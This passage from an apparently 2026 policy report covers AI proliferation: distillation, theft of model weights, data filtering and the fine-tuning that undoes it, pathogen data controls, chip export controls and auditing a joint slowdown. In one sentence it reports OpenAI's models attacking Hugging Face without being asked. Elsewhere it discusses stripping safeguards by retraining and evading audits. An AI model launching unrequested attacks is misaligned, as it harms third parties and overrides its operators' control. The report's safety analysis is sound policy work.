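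Distillation is unlikely to explain most of what these models can do. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. The dates also weaken the charge against Moonshot. When it released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days across two stretches. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one with 2.8 trillion weights. Still, a relatively small number of good examples can make a large difference late in training, so the accusation may be true and the effect important.

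In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its terms to refuse service to companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies are based. Such rules deter companies that have a reputation to lose, but not someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names. To prevent this, a developer has to check identities and look for suspicious patterns of use, which inconveniences honest customers and invades their privacy.

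A developer can avoid the leak altogether by letting only trusted partners use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Safeguards on a public model may also help, since a rival cannot learn hacking from answers the model refuses to give. Kimi K3's poor hacking score fits this explanation, though Moonshot may simply not have trained it for hacking. But a rival can also improve its model's hacking without another model's answers, as Z.ai did by letting GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments.

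### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets everything at once, including abilities that the developer has hidden from the public. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), described 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and proposed five levels of security:

| Level | A developer at this level can probably stop |
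|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put in a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. According to the report, SL5, its highest security level, was not achievable at the time, and developers would need years and help from governments to reach it.

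Model weights are large, so one of the simpler defences is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about 26 days to copy a 2.8-terabyte model, and someone might notice in that time. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It aimed these measures at criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim that they would stop a determined state.

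The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, from July 2025, exempts a model from the Act's duty to guard against theft if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense, because keeping a model's weights secret gives protection only until an equally capable model can be downloaded. Preventing the theft of Mythos 5 mattered a great deal in June and much less after 4 November. Preventing theft remains essential for models that a developer has not released at all, which may be much further ahead of those anyone can download.

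### Why Washington did not ban open models

American officials considered acting against Chinese open models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans: putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, issuing a security warning, making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches, and using powers over supply chains. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation stopped all four.

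Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable American models, revived the idea of a ban. Supporters claimed that Chinese companies had built their models with stolen American technology and that the models endangered national security. CEPA's *AI Confusion* treats these as separate claims. Senior officials spent weeks discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

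According to the same reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly defended open models, and an alliance Nvidia had started for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, OpenAI said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and later signed an open letter against regulating open weights, as did Google DeepMind.

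By then the White House was leaning towards banning only particular models, if any. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework the White House completed in August explicitly exempts released open models. No general ban followed, mainly because industry opposed it. American companies had also come to rely on cheap Chinese models that had few good domestic substitutes. Xi Jinping's planned visit in September gave officials another reason to wait.

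Such a ban would have taken Chinese models away from American companies, researchers and defenders such as Hugging Face, while criminals and anyone abroad could have gone on using downloaded copies. It might have protected companies from hidden flaws in the models, but a narrower rule for power grids or government agencies could do that. Writers for the Atlantic Council and Just Security both oppose a ban based on where a model comes from. The Just Security article instead proposes testing whether any model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to improve their safeguards before release, unless they can do without American customers.

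Stopping American developers from publishing weights would be easier to enforce, but it would delay attackers only if nobody else published anything as good. On Raschka's index, the best American open model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An attacker who had no access to American open models could still have used a better Chinese one. For a restriction on open weights to slow the spread of hacking ability, Chinese developers would have to accept it too.

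## Whether restricting training data gives protection

Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the later stages of the model's training. This kind of data filtering is a developer's decision about its own model. A government or a scientific archive can go further by limiting who may obtain the data, which would affect every developer. Both measures apply to narrow collections of dangerous material, not to the general text behind much of the recent gain in algorithmic efficiency. They also depend on each other, because anyone who has the missing data can use it to retrain a filtered model.

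### Teaching a model less biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on a filtered version of it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Another language model compiled the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these words, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small model then reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one covers the dangerous topics or just ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1% as much compute as training the language model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second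 stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted words. These made up about 8% to 9% of the total, and many were presumably harmless.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can easily beat chance on this test without knowing the material, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

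On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best safeguards added after training. On the second, they did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in 53 subjects outside biology, or in common sense and reading comprehension.

The filter suited this test unusually well because its blocklist came from a collection of documents that accompanies the test. A developer without such a collection would probably miss more of the material it wanted to remove. A model that scores low on a test of facts might also still be able to help with a weapon.

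### Retraining and looking things up

Developers can also add safeguards after the main training run, by training a model to refuse some requests or to "unlearn" a subject, but these safeguards are easy to remove, as with Llama 2 Chat. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because other researchers had found that it held up poorly against retraining and made models less fluent.

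The researchers compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents. The filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same text.

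The team then retrained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the models' original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute for such retraining costs less than $100.

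O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting the text could be the bigger obstacle. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need experts willing to help. These requirements might stop a lone attacker with a rented chip, but they would hardly stop a government with its own weapons scientists.

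Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could then simply read the page without the model's help. That holds if the attacker wants a single fact, but someone without training in biology may need the model to explain ten papers and combine them.

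Circuit breaking adds protection that filtering lacks, because it made the models worse at using the supplied abstracts. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but none withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text.

The developer of a closed model could train it without sensitive biology, keep that material in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. Some researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's weights, so that a developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for approved scientists.

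### What Moonshot removed

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although the company had not set out to build a hacking model. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

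Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own test. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies. The programs include the core of the Linux operating system, with its usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
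| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The scores for K3 and DeepSeek's model come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The British test in December showed that the released model still hacks about as well as Mythos 5.

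Moonshot wanted only to ensure that its open weights did not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and, according to Moonshot, below closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. But like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Moonshot's standard still allows the danger to grow with every release.

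Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having, and would like other developers to publish the same one. It is a better guide to real products than an experiment on a small model, but it is an incomplete test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original pretraining presumably remained.

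### Facts, skills and inclinations

After filtering, O'Brien's models scored about as well as chance on one biology test, while Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability. One likely reason is that the biology test measures knowledge of facts. Only a small share of documents would mention, say, which mutations appeared in a particular experiment with a virus, and a model trained on none of them would have little else to help it work out the answer.

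Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, spot the programmer's mistake, predict what the computer will do and keep trying when an attempt fails. A good programmer does the same things when fixing a bug. If a developer removed everything that teaches these skills from the training data, the model would no longer be useful for programming. A model can also practise in reinforcement learning and discover techniques that weren't in its training documents.

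The two experiments differ in more than their subject, so this explanation is only probable. O'Brien and colleagues filtered small models' data from the start of training and tested them with a quiz, while Moonshot filtered a very large model's data late in training and tested it on practical tasks. A large model trained from the start without any security material might lose more hacking ability than K3.1 Pro did. Similarly, a large model trained on filtered biology data might be able to reason its way to answers that a small one could only guess.

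O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish between what a model knows and how it is inclined to behave. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little to prevent such behaviour because a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering is poor protection against loss of control, where people worry about what a model will try to do as well as what it knows.

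None of these experiments tested chemistry. The exact procedure for making a particular poison is a fact, and filtering might remove it as it removed facts about viruses. But a model that understands ordinary chemistry well might work out a missing step, and no developer would want to remove ordinary chemistry from the training data. Gupta and Reddie distinguish between describing a nerve agent and designing a way to make one. A filtered model could fail a test that asks for a description and still make progress on the design.

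### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models for biology work on the letters that represent DNA or proteins instead of words. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request", so safety depends more on who can use them and what data went into them.

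The developers of two well-known models left out viral data for this reason. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The open version of ESM3, which models proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both did poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved its predictions, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much ability the exclusion had removed.

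Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, made that comparison by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good with all others. The effect grew with model size. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much over the same range of sizes (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models. Research on small language models has found the same trend, which suggests that filtering may remove more from large models than O'Brien's experiment could show.

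But further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all the lost ability, at a cost that even a small laboratory could easily afford. The cost rose with the size of the model, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

These tests measured how well a model predicts the properties of proteins. No one has yet established how such scores relate to the danger of someone making a harmful virus. Still, a safeguard that anyone can easily undo with public data gives little protection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary.

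### Who may have pathogen data

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a five-level system based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

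| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Registered users, whose downloads the archive logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity |
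| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or evade treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would submit programs and receive only results that had passed a check. English health researchers already use a similar system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. For AI, the operators would also have to supply large numbers of chips and stop users from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

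An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. They would have a guaranteed date for a decision and a right to appeal.

*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends a similar division for chatbots. Developers would remove the most dangerous material before training and have their models refuse questions about it. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions could ask about other sensitive subjects. Neighbouring fields have ways of verifying scientists, but no one has used them systematically for AI and biology.

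### Old data, vaccines and vague definitions

The most obvious objection to these levels is that much of the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues used only public sequences, and archives can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and apply their rules only to new data. They expect the greatest danger to come from experiments that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour, which are expensive and need expertise. If they are right, controlling data from future experiments could still matter a great deal, but the controls come too late if old sequences are enough to train a dangerous model.

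Vaccine developers need much of the same data that an attacker would want. To design a vaccine that will keep working, they have to know how a virus might change to evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues would give these scientists access and lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Lifting the restrictions helps once officials recognise an outbreak, but not in the weeks before, when an unknown laboratory may be the first to notice something odd. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to approve requests for human genetic data. Without the guaranteed deadlines, data controls could easily slow vaccine research in the same way.

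Scientists also disagree about which data is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules for depending on whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because researchers cannot apply such a vague standard consistently. Yet their own definitions cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They call the levels preliminary and want the Board to replace these phrases with lists of virus families, types of experiment and amounts of data. Until those lists exist, it is hard to say how much ordinary research the proposed rules would cover.

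A model might also infer the restricted information. Several existing models use only a virus's sequence, and none of the experimental data that the upper levels protect, to predict how well it will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise this well.

Maiwald and colleagues offer some evidence against the worry that models can infer the missing data from what remains. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models became worse mainly at those families, despite what they had learned from other viruses. But the protection was incomplete, because training a filtered model further on experimental results for non-viral proteins partly restored its predictions about viral mutations. The models were also small, and larger ones may infer more.

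If the controls held, they would make filtering training data much more useful. An attacker could download a filtered model but would lack the data to retrain it, so developers could publish the weights of biological models with less risk. The same approach gives little protection against hacking, because the programming text and exercises that build the skill are widely available, and a model can generate its own practice exercises.

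Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that every country with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, because one open archive abroad could supply everyone else. They expect governments to cooperate, since no country gains from the spread of tools for making pandemics.

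## Whether chip controls help or hinder a joint slowdown

Slowing AI down together would require the United States and China to give up a great deal, whereas common rules for pathogen data would require little of either. Each would also suspect the other of cheating on a slowdown. Chip controls might help by giving the United States time and something to bargain with. They might also convince the Chinese government that talk of safety is a cover for keeping China weak, or strengthen China's chip industry until the United States has little left to offer.

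### Why Amodei wants both a slowdown and export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two spent on safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

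Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. But under the plan, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a condition Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, Amodei expects those projects to take the risks that American companies had avoided, or to give China military dominance.

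Export controls matter to this plan because they protect the lead that a slowdown would use up. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three bills Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Anthropic had taken this position before it called for a slowdown. Presenting the company's case in Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

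Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A country needs more than a better model to build drones, and China may be ahead in factories while America is ahead in software. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it will reliably obey whichever government gets it first.

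The condition may also be easier to meet than it sounds. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies would then have no newer American models to distil or methods to steal. *America First* questions whether China would overtake the United States at all.

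### The case for selling, and who profits

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and his allies draw the opposite conclusion about chips. According to Rhodium Group, they believe that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and that the United States loses the chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American compute. They also regard AI that helps to build better AI as a normal step in AI development, so they see less need for a slowdown.

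Dependence could be useful in a negotiation, because a country that buys most of its chips from America has more to lose by breaking an agreement than one that makes its own. But to gain this leverage, the United States would first have to supply the chips, which would keep working for years even if it later cut off sales. It would also need a buyer willing to become dependent. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does. Beijing's resistance is a serious problem for Huang's argument, although it might have been less determined if the controls had never existed.

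The companies in this dispute all have money at stake. Nvidia wants the Chinese sales it lost to the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A chip shortage in China weakens those competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Chinese chipmakers also gain, because both American controls and Beijing's import limits protect them from competition with Nvidia.

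According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The same threat can evidently support opposite policies, so it helps to judge each argument apart from the financial interests of whoever makes it. Amodei's argument holds if his estimates of the lead and the danger are right, and Huang's holds if Chinese companies really would stay dependent.

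### A race between two players

How long a leader can afford to stop depends on its lead and on how fast the follower moves without it:

time available = lead ÷ follower's speed while the leader is stopped

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and half of the follower's normal speed comes from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower continues at half speed and needs 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months to catch up, roughly what the AI Futures Project estimates for China. If chip controls cut the follower's speed to 0.4 of normal, the leader can stop for 15 months. If the controls instead lead the follower to build a strong chip industry and its speed rises to 0.6 of normal, the leader can stop for only 10 months.

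Having time to slow down doesn't mean that a leader will use it. Consider two countries racing to build a powerful and dangerous AI system. To keep the sums simple, the follower now copies nothing, and it rushes unless the two have an agreement. The numbers are invented:

- Careful work takes nine months longer than hasty work. The chance of disaster is 10% with careful work and 30% with hasty work.
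- Finishing first is worth 100 points to a country that is at least a year ahead, because it can exploit its advantage before the other arrives. With a smaller margin it is worth 60.
- Finishing second is worth 20 points, or nothing to a country a year or more behind.
- If both agree to be careful, the result is worth 70 points to each.
- A disaster leaves both with nothing.

If a leader with a ten-month lead is careful alone, it finishes one month ahead of the follower. It has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and getting 60 points, so the choice is worth 54. The other figures come from the same calculation:

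| Lead | Leader rushes | Leader is careful alone | Both agree to be careful | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42 | 14 | 63 | Agreement |
| 10 months | 42 | 54 | 63 | Agreement |
| 15 months | 70 | 54 | 63 | Rush |
| 24 months | 70 | 90 | 63 | Careful alone |

Lengthening the lead from six months to ten helps in the way Amodei hopes. The lead is then longer than the safety work, so the leader can be careful even without an agreement. It can also trust the follower a little, because it still finishes first if the follower cheats. With a six-month lead, the leader gets only 14 points if the follower cheats, and it should sign only if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below about 43%.

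A leader with a 15-month lead is tempted to rush because it can arrive more than a year ahead, an advantage it would lose by being careful. Only a much longer lead makes slowing down both safe and worthwhile. So a policy that lengthens the lead can make the leader more careful, less careful or neither, depending on how long the lead was to begin with. The leader's beliefs about its lead matter as much as the lead's length. A leader who thinks any lead is decisive would value a hasty win at 70 points even in the first row, and would refuse the agreement.

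The follower gains most from cutting corners when the race is close. If the leader is careful and has a six-month lead, a follower that rushes can finish first. If the lead is 15 months, the follower can no longer win, but rushing keeps it from falling a full year behind. If the lead is 24 months, rushing gains it nothing, though it might then consider theft, sabotage or force. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race raises the risk of war.

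The example leaves out the danger that a follower who finishes second with a hastily built system could still cause a disaster. That danger makes an agreement more valuable in every row and a long lead less reassuring.

### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei's first essay. Its spokesperson blamed "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for hindering cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

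The third position in the dispute is that controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, if America wants China's help with safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" American politicians' statements also give Chinese officials little reason to believe that the controls are meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, quotes Senator Chuck Schumer calling chip restrictions the "best tool we have to outcompete China".

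Some critics argue that the United States should have offered China an agreement first and imposed controls only if China refused, making clear that the controls would end when China signed. They say Washington already had plenty of leverage over China but lacked trust. The current rules don't include an offer to lift the controls in exchange for an agreement.

Yet less than two weeks after rejecting Amodei's essay, Beijing agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). They scheduled the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the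 American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Chip controls were in force throughout, so they don't rule out every kind of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed arms treaties during the Cold War while the West restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, because neither side has to give anything up or let inspectors into a data centre, and both benefit from hearing about an accident early.

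The United States then tightened its controls in November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. If the trust argument is right, that should make the next agreement harder to reach. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes Beijing's refusal to the current rivalry and suggests it could change once Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. The head of China's security ministry had already called for a faster effort to manage AI risks. In the two-player example, the follower always does better under an agreement that both sides keep. Beijing's reluctance therefore suggests that it doubts America would keep one, or that it considers the danger smaller than Amodei does.

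### What the leaders did with their lead

President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". This suggests that he thinks a narrow win is decisive and that a longer lead would not make his administration slow down.

The companies sounded more willing. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call within a day. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

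The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the model results Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, because research on better methods continues while the training run waits. That is a small part of a lead of 4 to 8 months, although six weeks sounds like a meaningful one. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay in capabilities, but even ten times as much would be less than a month.

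The waiting periods do more because they apply to each new model in turn, and each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimated their effect on AI that can do all AI research, and on AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Waiting period | All AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
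|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

None of these estimates comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. They are uncertain, and their agreement is not independent confirmation because both teams used the same model. The conclusion that pausing one training run achieves little is more reliable than any particular number. It fits Anthropic's disclosure that its models' recent gains came mostly from better methods, not larger runs.

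Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that, despite the company's wait, its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

American companies leave so much of their lead over China unused partly because they are also racing each other. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI would overtake it long before DeepSeek did. Chip controls can't solve that problem. Leicht points out that for a joint slowdown, the companies would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down, then on how to check it, and the government would have to remove legal obstacles and impose the agreement on any company that refused it. Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

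Lifland objects to Amodei's plan because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead over China. He would therefore halt AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China refused an agreement, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. On this view, export controls are mainly a fallback and can't replace an agreement, no matter how well they work.

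### Checking a slowdown by following the chips

An agreement needs some way to catch cheats, and compute is the obvious thing to check. An inspector can't see how many good ideas a company had last month but can find out what its chips were doing. Dean and Larsen set out how a company might account for all of its compute:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person or customer who ran it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved.
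2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs with the help of AI. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it did not count as capabilities research.
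4. An outside auditor checks the result.

A company could still cheat by running experiments on chips it rents elsewhere, by labelling capabilities work as something else, or by training on its conversations with customers. Dean and Larsen therefore want legal penalties for false reports, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the total error to about 6%, even for a company trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reported spending 20% on capabilities might be spending 26%. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, its software would then improve about 13% faster than the agreement allowed. A slowdown could still work with cheating on that scale. But nobody has yet run the scheme under pressure, and the first auditors could easily find tricks that Dean and Larsen's estimate didn't account for.

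AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety work and publish the code and results. A company that used those chips to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors, even though it had supplied all the compute. Another 70% might go to serving customers, leaving little for capabilities. But companies would be reluctant to use their best secret methods in experiments they had to publish, so the safety work might be less relevant to their newest models.

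Both schemes start with companies whose chips the auditors already know about. Governments also have to worry about secret projects and research that needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, an amount that no known method could reliably detect. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and concludes that an agreement would need to limit research as well as chips.

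A secret laboratory would still need bigger clusters to test which of its ideas work in large models, and those clusters are easier to spot.

Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, many with precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without showing foreign inspectors the company's secrets. Only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so investigators would know whom to interview.

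That last advantage may soon disappear. Once AI does most of the research, a secret project will need few people who could reveal it, and copies of an AI system are much harder to find than a missing scientist. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because no member has ever used its right to demand an inspection at short notice. Scher offers the list of methods as a starting point for development, and some are not ready to use.

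### Scarce chips or counted chips

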